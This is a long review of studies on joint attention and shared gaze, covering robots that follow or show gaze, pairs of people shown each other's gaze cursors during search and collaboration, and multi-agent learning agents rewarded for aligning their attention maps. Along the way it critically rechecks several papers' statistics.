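The videos show more clearly how the gaze helped. People tended to keep pointing until Leonardo looked at the right button, and to lower their hand when it looked back at them. If they wanted to name the blue button but saw that the robot was still looking at the red one, they quickly pointed to the red one and named that instead. With the other robot, people didn't discover that it had missed a gesture until they asked for that button, and by then it was hard to tell what had gone wrong. They often peered into this robot's eyes for a sign that it had noticed.

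This exchange comes closer to joint attention than anything Nagai's robot did. The person pointed, the robot looked, and when it looked back, the person could tell that the gesture had registered. But it is impossible to tell from the experiment how much of the saving came from gaze, because the shrugs and puzzled expressions changed at the same time. When Leonardo misheard a phrase, people could tell from its puzzled expression.

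The questionnaire results differed from the times. People with the expressive robot found it easier to understand, but the difference was significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. They did not rate the interaction as more effective.

### Responding to attention and checking for it

In *Effects of Responding to, Initiating and Ensuring Joint Attention in Human-Robot Interaction*, Huang and Thomaz (2011) changed fewer things between their experimental groups. They divided a robot's part in joint attention into responding to a partner's bid for attention, initiating a bid, and ensuring, which means checking that the partner is attending and trying again if not. Their first experiment tested responding, using an autonomous humanoid robot called Simon.

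Participants taught Simon the colours of three objects and then their names, such as "banana" for the yellow one. Simon could not learn an object's name until it had learned the colour, so an early failure made later teaching harder. In one group, Simon looked at an object when the person pointed to it or mentioned it using a word Simon already knew. In the other, it kept looking at the person's face. In both groups, its ears blinked whenever it heard speech, so that it would not seem switched off. Software failures spoiled four of the 24 sessions, which left ten people in each group.

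| Average per person | Simon looked at the object | Simon kept looking at the person |
|---|---|---|
| Errors while teaching | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Unnecessary repeated labels | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Requests to confirm what it knew | 4.5 | 9.8 |

Huang and Thomaz report all of these differences as highly significant, but their test values are larger than the published averages and spreads allow. A standard t-test on those figures gives about 3.4 for errors and 2.8 for confirmations, both above the significance threshold of about 2.1, but only about 1.4 for repeated labels, which is not significant. They also report that people recovered from errors in 4 steps on average when Simon responded, compared with about 23 when it didn't. But an average of 0.2 errors among ten people means two errors in total, so the 4-step average comes from two people at most.

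The drop in errors is still good evidence that a responsive gaze helps people teach a robot. People without it mostly made errors by teaching too fast, because they had no sign of whether the last lesson had worked. Most people with it said they used Simon's head or gaze to check. Those with the responsive gaze also rated Simon higher on all seven questions, including how intelligent it seemed and how good a partner it would make, so the measures of performance and perception agreed in this experiment.

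It is less clear whether Simon needed to use gaze. Simon's gaze showed people that it had detected the gesture and recognised the word, but a small lamp beside each object could have given them the same information. Huang and Thomaz ask whether people would benefit as much if Simon flashed its ears, but they didn't test this. If a lamp worked equally well, the benefit would come from quick feedback, which a robot without a face could also provide.

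Their second experiment tested ensuring joint attention. Fifteen people watched videos of the robot Simon in scripted scenes and ranked different versions of each scene. In one scene, Simon was about to present a poster when its visitor walked off to answer a phone call. In the fullest version, Simon waited for the visitor to return, then glanced at the visitor occasionally while it talked. In the most basic version, it gave the presentation with nobody there. In another scene, Simon had a message for a man who had just spilled his coffee, and it either waited until he had cleaned up or delivered the message without waiting.

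When Huang and Thomaz asked which behaviour people would design for such a robot, 14 of the 15 chose the fullest version in each of these scenes. People also thought the fullest version would help the person in the video take in more, but nobody measured what that person remembered. A 2006 trial of a storytelling robot by Mutlu, Hodgins and Forlizzi provided some evidence on memory. According to Staudte and Crocker, people recalled the robot's story better if it had looked at them more often.

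Earlier robots did not check whether a partner was attending, the step that would matter most in Ann and Ben's stag hunt. Unfortunately, Huang and Thomaz tested this step only with videos, because Simon could not yet judge reliably where a person was attending, and a wrong judgement would have confused the comparison. Neither experiment separately varied whether the robot initiated joint attention.

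### When a robot looks before it names something

A robot that talks can also use referential gaze, a look at an object that shows a partner what is meant or what comes next. People look at an object about 800 to 1,000 milliseconds before they name it, and their listeners usually look at it 200 to 400 milliseconds after the name begins. A listener who follows the speaker's gaze could find the object about a second sooner.

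Staudte and Crocker tested this with videos of a robot that had a pair of cameras on a turning mount instead of a face. They scripted its movements and gave it a synthetic voice. In one video the robot stood behind a table that held a cylinder, a shorter pink pyramid, a taller brown pyramid and three other objects. It said in German that the cylinder was taller than the pyramid that was pink. In one version its cameras settled on the pink pyramid about a second before the word "pyramid", and in another they settled on the brown one. In a third version the robot glanced down and up before it spoke, and gave no further clue.

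The 48 participants pressed a button to say whether each sentence was true. They could do this without watching the robot, since the sentence's last word always identified the pyramid. The table shows estimates from Staudte and Crocker's statistical model of how much longer participants took than when the robot had looked at the pyramid it then named.

| Where the robot had looked | Extra time, true sentences | Extra time, false sentences |
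|---|---|---|
| At neither pyramid | about 150 ms | about 155 ms |
| At the wrong pyramid | about 345 ms | about 205 ms |

A correct look saved about 150 milliseconds compared with no look. A wrong look seems to have slowed people down, mainly when the sentence was true, but across true and false sentences together the difference from no look was not statistically significant. Staudte and Crocker describe gaze as both helping and disrupting comprehension, but the evidence that it helps is stronger. The saving is small for any one sentence. It might add up over a long assembly job with hundreds of instructions, but someone asking a robot for a cup would not notice it.

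The saving has at least two possible explanations. The robot's movement may have drawn people's eyes to the right place before they heard the word, as a flash of light would. Or people may have taken its gaze as a sign of what it meant to talk about. To distinguish between these explanations, Staudte and Crocker had 36 new participants correct the robot's mistakes aloud, with no time pressure. If the robot falsely said that the cylinder was taller than the brown pyramid, a person could reply that it was shorter than the brown one or taller than the pink one. The choice showed which pyramid the person thought the robot had meant.

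When the robot's gaze gave no clue, about two-thirds of the corrections kept the brown pyramid, which the robot had named. People kept it more often when the robot looked at it. When the robot looked at the pink pyramid, people chose pink only slightly more often than when its gaze gave no clue. The robot's gaze mostly strengthened what it said and seldom overrode it.

The robot's gaze sometimes misled people into correcting a true sentence. They did so in 21 trials when the robot looked at the wrong pyramid, in four when it looked at the right one, and in one when it gave no clue.

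Staudte and Crocker conclude that people read the robot's gaze as a sign of its intention. The corrections to false sentences support this fairly well, because people had plenty of time to look around before they answered. The corrections to true sentences support it less. Staudte and Crocker suspect that in those trials people never looked at the pyramid the robot had named, and a movement that merely caught their eye could have the same effect. In a follow-up, Staudte and Crocker found that gaze could help comprehension without being closely timed to the words. This is evidence against the simplest version of the eye-catching explanation, in which the robot's gaze helps only because it comes just before the name.

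The researchers call the effect joint attention, but they observed only listeners following the robot's gaze. The robot appeared in a recording and could not notice the listeners, so the saving of 150 milliseconds did not depend on the robot being aware of them.

*I reach faster when I see you look* (Boucher, Pattacini and colleagues, 2012) extended the study of gaze from people's understanding to their actions. Two people first cooperated face to face, and then a humanoid robot took one partner's place. People reached for the right object sooner when they could see where their partner was looking, whether the partner was a human or the robot. The robot's gaze followed a programmed rule. Reaching earlier matters more for joint work than pressing a button earlier, because a partner who has already started moving can hand something over or get out of the way. The benefit again went only one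 way, with the robot's gaze speeding up the person's reach.

### A robot that followed its user's gaze

Mehlmann's group at Augsburg University had the robot use the person's gaze, rather than the reverse, in *Exploring a Model of Gaze for Grounding in Multimodal HRI* (Mehlmann, Häring and colleagues, 2014). "Grounding" here means building and repairing the understanding that both partners believe they share.

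*Modeling Grounding for Interactive Social Companions* (Mehlmann, Janowski and André, 2016) describes a small humanoid robot, NAO, that guided a person in sorting puzzle pieces of different shapes, sizes and colours into slots on a touch-sensitive table. The person wore an eye tracker, so the robot did not have to estimate gaze from head angle, which is difficult. When the tracker detected that the person was looking at a new object, the robot turned to look at it too. A sudden noise could draw the robot's gaze away for two seconds before it resumed following the person's. The program chose the robot's actions during the game, but took its lines and gestures from scenes written in advance.

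According to the summary in *Gaze detection as a social cue to initiate natural human-robot collaboration* (Lavit Nicora, Prajod and colleagues, 2024), people sorted the pieces faster when the robot followed their gaze, and they needed fewer placement attempts and fewer clarifications. Mehlmann and colleagues add that people found the interaction more pleasant. Of the studies here, this one shows the most direct improvement in a shared task from a robot's reading of human gaze.

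The robot used the gaze data in two ways, however, and either could have helped. It visibly looked where the person looked, which may have reassured the person, as Simon's gaze did. It also used the data to work out what the person meant. If someone says "the green one" when there are two green pieces, a robot that knows which piece they are looking at doesn't need to ask. This would reduce clarifications even if the robot never moved its head. Giving a motionless robot the same eye-tracking data would separate the two effects. If it did just as well, the gain would come from better information about the person rather than from the person seeing the robot attend.

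### Gaze cueing and the missing reflex

Psychologists measure how another's gaze affects attention in a more controlled way. Gaze cueing is the effect of another's gaze direction on how fast or accurately a person responds to a target at the place looked at. In a typical experiment, a face in the middle of a screen looks left or right. A moment later a target, such as a letter, appears on one side, and the person presses a key as soon as they see it. The cueing effect is the average response time when the face looked away from the target minus the average when it looked towards it. If someone averages 315 milliseconds in the first case and 300 in the second, the effect is 15 milliseconds.

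The face looks toward the target only half the time, so following its gaze doesn't help people predict where the target will appear. If they still respond faster when the target is on the side the face looked at, their attention has probably shifted by reflex. Staudte and Crocker cite experiments by Driver and colleagues in which an uninformative gaze had an effect only when the target followed within about 300 milliseconds, which also suggests a reflex.

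Admoni and Scassellati (2012), in *Robot gaze is different from human gaze*, used this method to compare robots with other cues. Human faces, line drawings of faces and even plain arrows shifted people's attention by reflex, but robot gaze did not. Admoni and colleagues had reported the same null result in 2011 with two robots, one humanlike and one very simple, so a lack of human features doesn't seem to explain it. People may need so much longer to read the direction of an unfamiliar face that the brief period in which the reflex occurs has passed.

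This seems to be a problem for the experiments in which robot gaze helped, particularly for Staudte and Crocker, who thought that people might be following their robot's cameras by reflex. They pointed out that people kept following the cameras even though the robot named the object it had looked at in only about 55% of the videos. But the table held six objects, and once the robot had mentioned the cylinder, five remained. A random guess would be right 20% of the time, so people had good reason to deliberately follow a cue that was right 55% of the time. They also had plenty of time to do so, since the cameras took about 1.7 seconds to move and then rested on the object for almost another second before the robot named it.

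The benefit and the null result are compatible because they concern different abilities. The cueing test measures whether a gaze that carries no information moves attention within a fraction of a second. In the joint tasks, the gaze carried information, and people had a second or more to use it. The people who taught Leonardo and Simon had chosen the object themselves, so they didn't need the robot to direct their attention, and they looked at the robot to see whether it had understood.

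In the cueing test, arrows shifted people's attention but robots did not. Since arrows can't see, the test doesn't measure whether people treat something as a partner that sees, which limits what one can infer from the robots' failure. The lack of a reflexive response to a robot's gaze probably matters most when people have no time to think, such as when a robot glances at a falling tool.

Deliberately reading a partner's gaze takes some effort, so one would expect it to help mainly when people still have something to find out about the task. Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016), in *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations*, tested this by giving people more steps to memorise or interrupting them partway through. The robot's nonverbal behaviour made little difference when the task was easy. When the task was hard, people remembered more and finished sooner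 with the robot's cues than without them. Leonardo's sessions followed the same pattern, as the groups differed by 18 seconds when there was at most one error and by nearly five minutes when there were five or more.

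## Pairs of people shown each other's gaze, 2008 to 2026

When Simon or Leonardo looked at an object, people learned that the robot had registered it, but they also saw a more responsive and perhaps friendlier machine. Experiments with pairs of people at separate screens mostly separate these two effects. Eye trackers record where each person is looking, and a marker on the screen, called a gaze cursor, shows this to their partner. The cursor has no facial expressions, and researchers can switch it off without changing anything else.

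### Searching for an O among Qs

In *Coordinating cognition* (2008), Brennan, Chen and colleagues gave people a deliberately tedious task, which was to search for an O in a display of scattered Qs. The two letters differ by one short stroke, so searchers have to check them more or less one at a time. Some people searched alone. Others searched in pairs from separate places, and could see each other's gaze cursor, talk to each other, or both.

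All three kinds of pair outperformed the solitary searchers. The pairs with only the cursor did best, searching about twice as fast as one person alone and dividing the work without speaking. They were faster than the pairs who had the cursor and could also talk, which is surprising because the talking pairs could have kept quiet.

Brennan and colleagues attribute the difference to the time and effort of coordinating by speech. A search like this takes a few seconds, and saying "I'll take the top half" takes at least one. Speech is also poor at describing places. Niehorster, Cornelissen and colleagues point out in *Searching with and against each other* (2018) that a person can quickly say "left" but probably not an exact position, whereas the cursor shows the position at every moment. Two people probably also keep talking after they have settled who searches which side, when they have little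 left to say.

Two people who ignored each other would also search faster than one, so a pair's doubled speed doesn't by itself show that the cursor helped. Wahn and Schmitz (2022), in *Labor division in collaborative visual search*, a review of 15 articles, explain that Brennan and colleagues therefore paired up solitary searchers after the fact and took the faster of the two times on each trial. Real pairs with the cursor were faster than these artificial pairs. Wahn and Schmitz add that accuracy in most such experiments is above 90% and hardly differs between people searching alone and together, so pairs don't seem to be faster because they are careless.

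### Twenty places to look

A small example shows how much a pair can gain by not searching the same places. Suppose a target is equally likely to be in any of 20 places, every look takes the same time, and nobody checks a place twice.

| Who searches, and how | Average looks per person until someone finds the target | Looks per person to be sure there is no target |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 10.5 | 20 |
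| Ann and Ben, in the same order | 10.5 | 20 |
| Ann and Ben, each in a separate random order | 7.2 | 20 |
| Ann and Ben, ten places each | 5.5 | 10 |

If Ann and Ben go through the places in the same order and at the same pace, Ben adds nothing. If each follows a separate random order, the chance that neither has found the target before look number k is ((21 − k)/20)², and adding up these chances for all 20 looks gives an average of 7.2 looks. Dividing the places between them lowers the average to 5.5, which is 5 fewer than Ann needs alone. About 3.3 of the 5 looks saved come from having a second person, and 1.7 from not searching the same places.

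The results of Niehorster and colleagues are close to these proportions. Seventeen pairs searched a grid of 25 striped patches for the only one with upright stripes, and a red outline marked the cell where the partner was looking. The median search time was 5.80 seconds alone and 2.84 seconds together, and the error rate was 2% in both cases. Simulated pairs, built from the solitary trials in much the same way as Brennan's, took about 0.94 seconds longer than the real ones. Seeing the partner's gaze therefore seems to account for about a third of the time saved, and having a second searcher for the rest. The real pairs also spent less time than the simulated pairs on cells that the partner had already checked.

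The close match may be partly luck. Everyone did the solitary trials first, so practice could explain some of the advantage over the simulated pairs. When the same pairs competed, they overlapped more but found targets slightly faster, and made errors in 5% of trials. Brennan and colleagues compared separate groups of people, so practice can't explain their result. Messmer and colleagues ran an experiment that Niehorster and colleagues describe as very similar to Brennan's, but found pairs only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as one person. In the example above, two people who ignore each other are about 1.5 times as fast as one. If real searchers are similar, watching the cursor in Messmer's experiment took each person more time than avoiding overlap saved.

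The last column of the table matters when there may be no target. Two people who don't know what the other has checked must each search the whole display before reporting that the target is absent, but a pair who split the display could each stop after searching half, provided they trust each other. *Shared Gaze in Collaborative Visual Search* (Siirtola, Špakov and colleagues, 2019) repeated the search for an O among Qs, with an O present in half the trials.

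| | One searcher | Pair with gaze cursors |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find the O | 3.9 s | 2.5 s |
| Average time to conclude correctly that there was none | 6.5 s | 5.4 s |
| Errors in 768 trials | 67 | 33 |

Pairs took 37% less time than people searching alone when they found the O, and only 18% less when there wasn't one. Most pairs divided the display, but people typically searched their own part carefully and then glanced over their partner's part before either answered. The cursor showed where the partner had looked but not how carefully. This checking was probably useful, since pairs made half as many errors. However, only four people searched alone, only four pairs took part, and no pairs searched without cursors, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of the gain came from seeing gaze.

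Three searchers were faster than two, averaging 3.3 seconds per trial compared with 4.0, but they got in each other's way more. Wahn and Schmitz also report that pairs usually split a display in half even when one partner is much quicker. A partner who searches twice as fast as the other should take two-thirds of the display.

### Bringing a partner to the same spot

In all these searches, the trial ended as soon as one person answered. Neider, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Coordinating spatial referencing using shared gaze*, instead required both partners to find the target before they could finish. The partners, who were in separate places, looked for a sniper who appeared at random in one of the windows of a city scene. They could talk, see each other's gaze cursors, or do both.

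Pairs finished sooner with shared gaze than with speech, mainly because the second partner needed less time to find the sniper once the first had done so. Describing one window among dozens takes a long sentence, but a cursor resting on it immediately shows the partner where to look. In the 20-place example, if Ann finds the target on her fifth look while Ben is searching the other half, Ben has 15 places left to check. He would need 8 more looks on average without help, but only one with Ann's cursor.

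The cursor did not help with the first part of the task. Siirtola and colleagues report that one partner found the sniper in about the same time in every condition, which suggests that the pairs with cursors had not divided the scene between them. The requirement to agree may have caused this, because a searcher who must join the partner quickly has to watch the partner's cursor while searching. In a later experiment by Yamani and colleagues, which also required agreement, partners' searches overlapped more with gaze cursors than without them, and sharing gaze slowed the search.

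Ann and Ben gain by looking at different places while they search and at the same place once one of them has found the target, and the same cursor helps them do both. Artificial agents that have to cover a space together can also gain by avoiding overlap.

Searching for a target and confirming it benefit from different kinds of signal. Wahn and Schmitz describe a 2015 experiment by Wahn and colleagues that divided the screen into 21 sections and gave each its own tone, so that people could hear roughly where their partner was looking. People searched faster with the tones than with a visible cursor, probably because listening left their eyes free, but they confirmed the target faster with the cursor, which marked the exact spot.

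Partners who search successfully in this way attend to different things, so this isn't joint attention. It does meet the other half of the definition, since each knows where the other is attending and knows that both can see each other's cursors. This awareness helps them search, but they would lose the benefit if they both looked at the same place. Even the awareness need not be mutual. If Ann can see Ben's cursor and stays out of his half, they avoid overlap whether or not Ben knows that she can see it, which makes searching quite unlike the stag hunt. Agreeing on a target is closer to joint attention, because Ann has to know that Ben is looking at it too before she can treat it as agreed.

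### Displays that help and displays that distract

Most joint work mixes these two jobs, and a constantly moving gaze cursor can then get in the way. In D'Angelo and Gergle's *Gazed and Confused* (2016), 18 pairs assembled 16-piece puzzles. To join two pieces, the partners had to select one each at the same moment, so they had to keep agreeing on what they were talking about. They worked side by side at one display, or at separate screens with or without gaze cursors.

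Pairs took 176 seconds on average side by side, 232 seconds apart with gaze cursors, and 223 seconds apart without them. The difference between working apart with and without cursors was not significant. People used phrases like "this one" about 23 times on average when they could see each other's gaze and 17 times when they could not, which means they relied less on descriptions when gaze was visible. When the eye tracking was slightly off, though, a person could describe one piece while appearing to look at another, and some pairs didn't notice that they had settled on different pieces. One participant, asked to look where the partner was looking, replied that the partner's eyes were moving a lot.

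People move their eyes for many reasons, so a partner can't easily tell whether a look is meant to show something. A mouse pointer is less ambiguous because people mostly move it on purpose. *Searching with and against each other* discusses an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which a novice solved a puzzle while seeing either an expert's gaze or the expert's mouse pointer. Novices did better with the gaze than with no guidance, and better still with the pointer. Seeing pointers may also explain part of the advantage of sitting side by side in D'Angelo and Gergle's puzzles, because only those pairs could see each other's mouse pointers.

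D'Angelo and Gergle then compared different ways of showing gaze in *An Eye For Design* (2018). Forty-eight pairs talked while they searched detailed pictures for hidden objects. In half of the searches, both partners had to find the same object, and whoever found it first helped the other.

| What the partners saw | Typical time for the second partner to find the object | Time both spent in the same quarter of the picture |
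|---|---|---|
| No gaze display | 12 s | 72% |
| Heat map of the partner's last 14 seconds of looking | 9 s | 75% |
| Dot on the partner's current position, with a short trail | 7 s | 78% |
| Circle that appeared only when both looked at the same area | 7 s | 73% |

The times in the table are converted from published logarithms, which must be base 10 given how long the sessions lasted, and the last one corrects an apparent misprint. The dot and the circle both helped the second partner significantly, but neither clearly shortened the whole search, which typically took about 50 seconds. A saving of 5 seconds is hard to detect in a total that long, and with the dot, extra overlap may have offset some of the saving. One participant said, "I couldn't help but follow it". Only the heat map clearly changed the total time. It made searches slower, partly because its coloured patches covered the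 objects people were looking for.

The circle is the most interesting of these displays because it appears only when both partners are looking at the same area. It shows them both that they share a focus, somewhat as the smile between father and daughter does. It helped the second partner about as much as the dot did, and people found it much less distracting. Some said they liked the confirmation that their partner was looking at the right spot. But the second partner could also use the circle to search, by looking around the area described until it appeared. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 5 seconds came from knowing that they shared a focus and how much from this extra clue to the object's position.

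People generally prefer subtle displays of a partner's gaze. Zhang and colleagues (2017) compared four kinds of display and found that users liked subtle ones better than detailed ones. *The Impact of Emotion Perception and Gaze Sharing on Collaborative Experience* (2026) reports that very explicit displays in that experiment were disruptive and raised privacy concerns.

### Learning from a diagram

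Shared gaze might matter less when people have to understand something than in simple tasks such as searching and pointing. Schneider and Pea tested this in 2013 with pairs of students who studied a diagram of how the brain processes what the eyes see. The students sat in different rooms and talked over an audio link. In some pairs, each student saw their partner's gaze as a light blue dot on the screen, and in the others they did not.

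Schneider's dissertation, *The role of joint visual attention in collaborative learning*, reports that pairs who could see each other's gaze collaborated better and learned more. Siirtola and colleagues note that the benefit was greatest for the "follower", the less dominant member of each pair, who could see which part of the diagram the "leader" was talking about. Sharing gaze did not harm the leaders. This suggests that much of the gain came from one student following the other's gaze, which does not require the leader to notice. An assistant that receives its user's gaze might benefit in a similar way.

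Because Schneider and Pea switched the display on for some pairs and off for others, the difference in learning is evidence that seeing gaze helped. Many other studies only record where partners look and report that successful pairs look at the same things more often. That correlation could arise even if shared gaze helps no one, because two students who both understand a diagram will tend to look at the part they are discussing. A correlation can even make overlapping gaze look helpful when it is harmful. In the experiment by Niehorster and colleagues, people whose gaze overlapped more rated the collaboration higher, although overlap slows a search down.

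### Which comes first when two people program together?

Golrang and Sharma (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment Drives Attention*, ask whether shared thinking leads to shared gaze or the reverse. They report three experiments in which a total of 182 pairs of programmers looked for bugs in a piece of code.

The measure of shared gaze divides the code into blocks of about six lines and records how much each partner looks at each block over 30 seconds. The score is 1 if both partners divide their gaze among the blocks in the same proportions and 0 if they look at none of the same blocks. Partners can score highly by looking at the same lines at different moments, without either knowing it, so the measure doesn't distinguish joint attention from parallel attention. The measure of shared thinking uses rapid changes in pupil size, which reflect mental effort, and scores how closely the partners' effort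 rises and falls together. A high score doesn't show that they share an understanding, since two people can struggle equally hard with different misunderstandings.

In the first experiment, 36 pairs worked without help. The pairs who fixed more bugs had more shared gaze and more shared effort. Golrang and Sharma then used a Granger test to check whether adding the past of one series improved predictions of the other over using that other series' past alone. Shared effort predicted later shared gaze in all of the stronger pairs and none of the weaker ones.

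Despite its name, Granger causality doesn't establish a cause. A remark by one partner, such as "I think the problem is in the scoring", could cause both changes by making the two of them think harder and then look at the scoring code. The order could also come partly from the measurements. Effort was scored over 10 seconds and gaze over 30, so if both changed at the same moment, the change would show up more slowly in the gaze score.

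The second experiment provides better evidence because it changed the conditions. It assigned 30 pairs to each of four groups.

| Help when the measures went off course | What predicted what | Rank by bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Effort predicted gaze in 10 of 30 pairs, with no clear direction in the rest | 4 |
| Partner's gaze region, and a prompt to talk | Gaze predicted effort in 26 of 30 pairs | 3 |
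| A hint about the bug | Effort predicted gaze in all 30 pairs | 2 |
| All three | Effort predicted gaze in all 30 pairs | 1 |

In the second group, where the editor showed people where their partner was looking, the order reversed, and shared gaze tended to come before shared effort. The order therefore isn't fixed, and the reversal counts against the idea that the different time windows produced the whole result. These pairs also fixed more bugs than those without help, so shared effort doesn't have to come first for a pair to do better. The paper's title is therefore too general, although it fits the stronger pairs who worked unaided.

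It is hard to draw conclusions about gaze from this ranking. The hints directed people to the relevant part of the code and explained the problem, which would help even a programmer working alone, so their success is weak evidence that aligning two people's effort works better than aligning their gaze. The second group received both the gaze display and a prompt to talk, and either could have produced its improvement. The third experiment, with 26 pairs, offered help when a program forecast trouble 30 seconds ahead, and people again fixed more bugs with the help than without it. That help combined gaze displays with other kinds of support, so the contribution of gaze is also hard to isolate.

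## Rewarding learning agents for attending to the same things, 2019 to 2021

People searching a screen for an O already know what an O is and that finding it ends the task. Learning agents start without such knowledge, and two untrained agents in a stag hunt on a grid seldom succeed together by chance. Several research groups looked for ways to make these chance successes more common, and one rewarded agents for attending to the same things.

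### How often two beginners try the same thing

If two agents on a grid with one stag and nine berries each head for a target at random, both will go for the stag only 1 time in 100. If they shared one randomly chosen target, both would go for the stag 1 time in 10. With three agents, the chance would fall to 1 in 1,000 if they chose separately but stay at 1 in 10 if they shared a target. The general difficulty, described in *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), is that the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations to choose from at every step.

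The gain from a shared focus would be smaller in practice, because an agent can attend to a target without going to it. Suppose the agents share a randomly chosen focus, but each heads for it only half the time and otherwise picks one of the ten targets at random. Both then try the stag about 1 time in 31.

Even this loose link could change what the agents learn. With Ann and Ben's payoffs of 5 for a stag and 1 for berries, an agent choosing independently finds its partner at the stag 10% of the time, so going there earns 0.5 on average, less than picking berries. With the loosely shared focus, it finds its partner there 32.5% of the time and earns about 1.6 on average, so hunting is the better choice from the start.

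This calculation requires only a random choice that both agents share, not attention. MAVEN provides one by drawing a random value at the start of each episode and giving it to all the agents, who keep it until the episode ends. Part of the training encourages different values to produce recognisably different joint behaviour, so each value becomes something like a plan that the whole team tries out. In a ten-step game, MAVEN's agents reached the best possible payoff of 13. Agents trained with QMIX, a standard method in which each agent explores by occasionally taking random actions separately, got stuck at 10. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly chose one goal for all the agents to explore towards, and their method beat the alternatives on tasks with rare rewards.

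### Acting on what both can see

In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) instead built agents that coordinate through common knowledge. Each agent knows how far its teammates can see. Under some assumptions, if agents A and B can see each other, their common knowledge is exactly the set of objects that both can see. If agent C can see A and B but they can't see C, then C has no common knowledge with them.

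Common knowledge lets A and B coordinate without sending messages. Each runs the same program on the same facts, arrives at the same joint choice and carries out its own part. Suppose the program gives a 60% chance that both hunt and a 40% chance that both pick berries. During training, the agents also share a source of random numbers, so they draw the same number and always make the same choice. If each agent instead chose independently with those odds, their choices would differ 48% of the time.

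However, a joint choice can't use anything that only one agent has seen. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore let the program for each pair leave the decision to the two agents individually, so that each can use everything it sees.

A small game tested how much this kind of awareness helps. A coin toss decided which of two payoff tables applied. Sometimes a marker made the result common knowledge, and otherwise each agent separately either learned it or didn't. Each agent always had a 75% chance of learning the result, and only the share that was common knowledge varied. Independent agents did equally well in all versions. Agents that could use common knowledge matched them when there was none, and rose to the level of a single central controller when everything the agents learned was common knowledge. This is cleaner evidence than most experiments with people offer, because each agent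 knew the same amount about the coin throughout, while what it could infer about its partner changed.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft II, with teams of three, five and eight units. Their agents learned faster and won more often than agents trained with the most closely matched alternative. They also learned faster than QMIX agents, though both reached similar win rates. When agents had much common knowledge, they nearly always used the joint choice.

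These agents need a rule for working out what is common knowledge, and the researchers supplied it in advance. The rule is based on what agents can see, which is much more than what they attend to. Two units facing each other across a battlefield may have common knowledge of eight enemies, but the joint program still has to choose which one to attack.

### Signals that redirect a partner

In *Attention manipulation in reinforcement learning agents*, Corcoll, Makkeh and colleagues (2019) studied how one agent could change what its partner attends to. They treated this as a prerequisite for joint attention, following Kaplan and Hafner's list of abilities. In one of their two environments, two agents gathered food and defended a fort, and each could see only a small area around itself. When one saw an enemy, its partner received a signal and could come to help.

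Agents with the signal learned to defend the fort and collect food earlier in training than agents without it. In the other environment, agents mined resources and earned more by unloading them at the same time. A signal that one agent's basket was full led them to unload together more often.

The environment sent the signals automatically, so no agent had to decide when its partner needed one. Corcoll and colleagues also measured the effect on attention through the partner's actions, comparing what it was likely to do with and without a given signal. This shows that the partner changed its behaviour in response to information from the other agent during the task, but showing that the partner was attending to the enemy would require a separate measure of attention.

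### A network with a record of where it looks

Lee, Jaques and colleagues, in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, presented at a robotics workshop in 2021, instead gave agents a reward for having similar attention maps. To do this they first needed an agent whose attention they could read. At each step, its network does the following:

1. It receives a picture of the whole grid and computes a set of features for every cell. It then adds a fixed pattern that marks each cell's position, so that information about location survives the later steps.
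2. The agent's memory of earlier steps produces four queries, which are lists of numbers that describe what to look for. The network compares each query with the features of every cell, and a closer match gives a higher score.
3. It turns each query's scores into an attention map. The four maps come from four "heads", as engineers call these parallel components.
4. It passes the weighted information from all four heads to the memory, along with the agent's own position and direction. The updated memory determines the next action and the next four queries.

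An agent's attention therefore depends on what has happened so far. An agent that has just picked up a key can start looking for the door. Lee and colleagues say this resembles human attention, as does the way the weights force the network to select a few parts of the scene. They acknowledge that the mechanism isn't directly equivalent to human joint attention.

The method averages each agent's four attention maps into one before comparing agents. If one head puts all its weight on the stag and the other three put theirs on a berry, the average is 0.25 for the stag and 0.75 for the berry. The average doesn't show which head attended to what, so two agents can have the same average map while their networks use the stag and the berry for different purposes.

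### Scoring the match

The measure of difference between two maps is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For maps A and B, one first computes a midpoint map M, in which each cell has the average of its weights in A and B. The divergence is then

½ Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ bᵢ ln(bᵢ/mᵢ)

where aᵢ, bᵢ and mᵢ are the weights on cell i in the three maps. With natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats.

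For example, a scene might contain a stag, a berry and a wall. One agent has weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and attends mostly to the stag, while the other has weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and attends mostly to the berry. The midpoint is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The first sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45) + 0, or about 0.31. The second sum is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is about 0.31 nats.

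| First agent's map | Second agent's map | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.03 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.31 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.69 |

The last row shows the largest possible value. Two agents that both attend only to the wall have a divergence of 0, as do two agents that spread their attention evenly over everything. The measure also ignores distance. If each agent puts all its weight on a different cell, the divergence is 0.69 whether the cells are neighbours or in opposite corners of the grid. The score therefore favours agreement whether or not the agents attend to anything useful, so the task's own rewards have to direct their attention to what is useful.

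At each step, the joint attention reward is minus the sum of the divergences between every agent's map and every other agent's. The sum counts each pair twice, so the two agents in the worked example would each receive −0.62. The best possible score is 0, so the reward acts as a penalty for mismatch. Every agent receives the same joint attention reward, r′, and learns to maximise the discounted sum of r + βr′, where r is its task reward and β is the weight on joint attention.

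The weight starts at zero because agents' attention is likely to be noisy early in training, and an agent would learn nothing from matching its partner's noise. It then rises steadily to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps. At that weight, a hundred steps of the mismatch in the worked example would reduce each agent's reward by 0.62, less than the value of one berry. A reward this small is unlikely to outweigh a stag, but it could sway an agent's choice between options that otherwise look about equally good, as they do to an agent that hasn't yet learned what a stag is worth.

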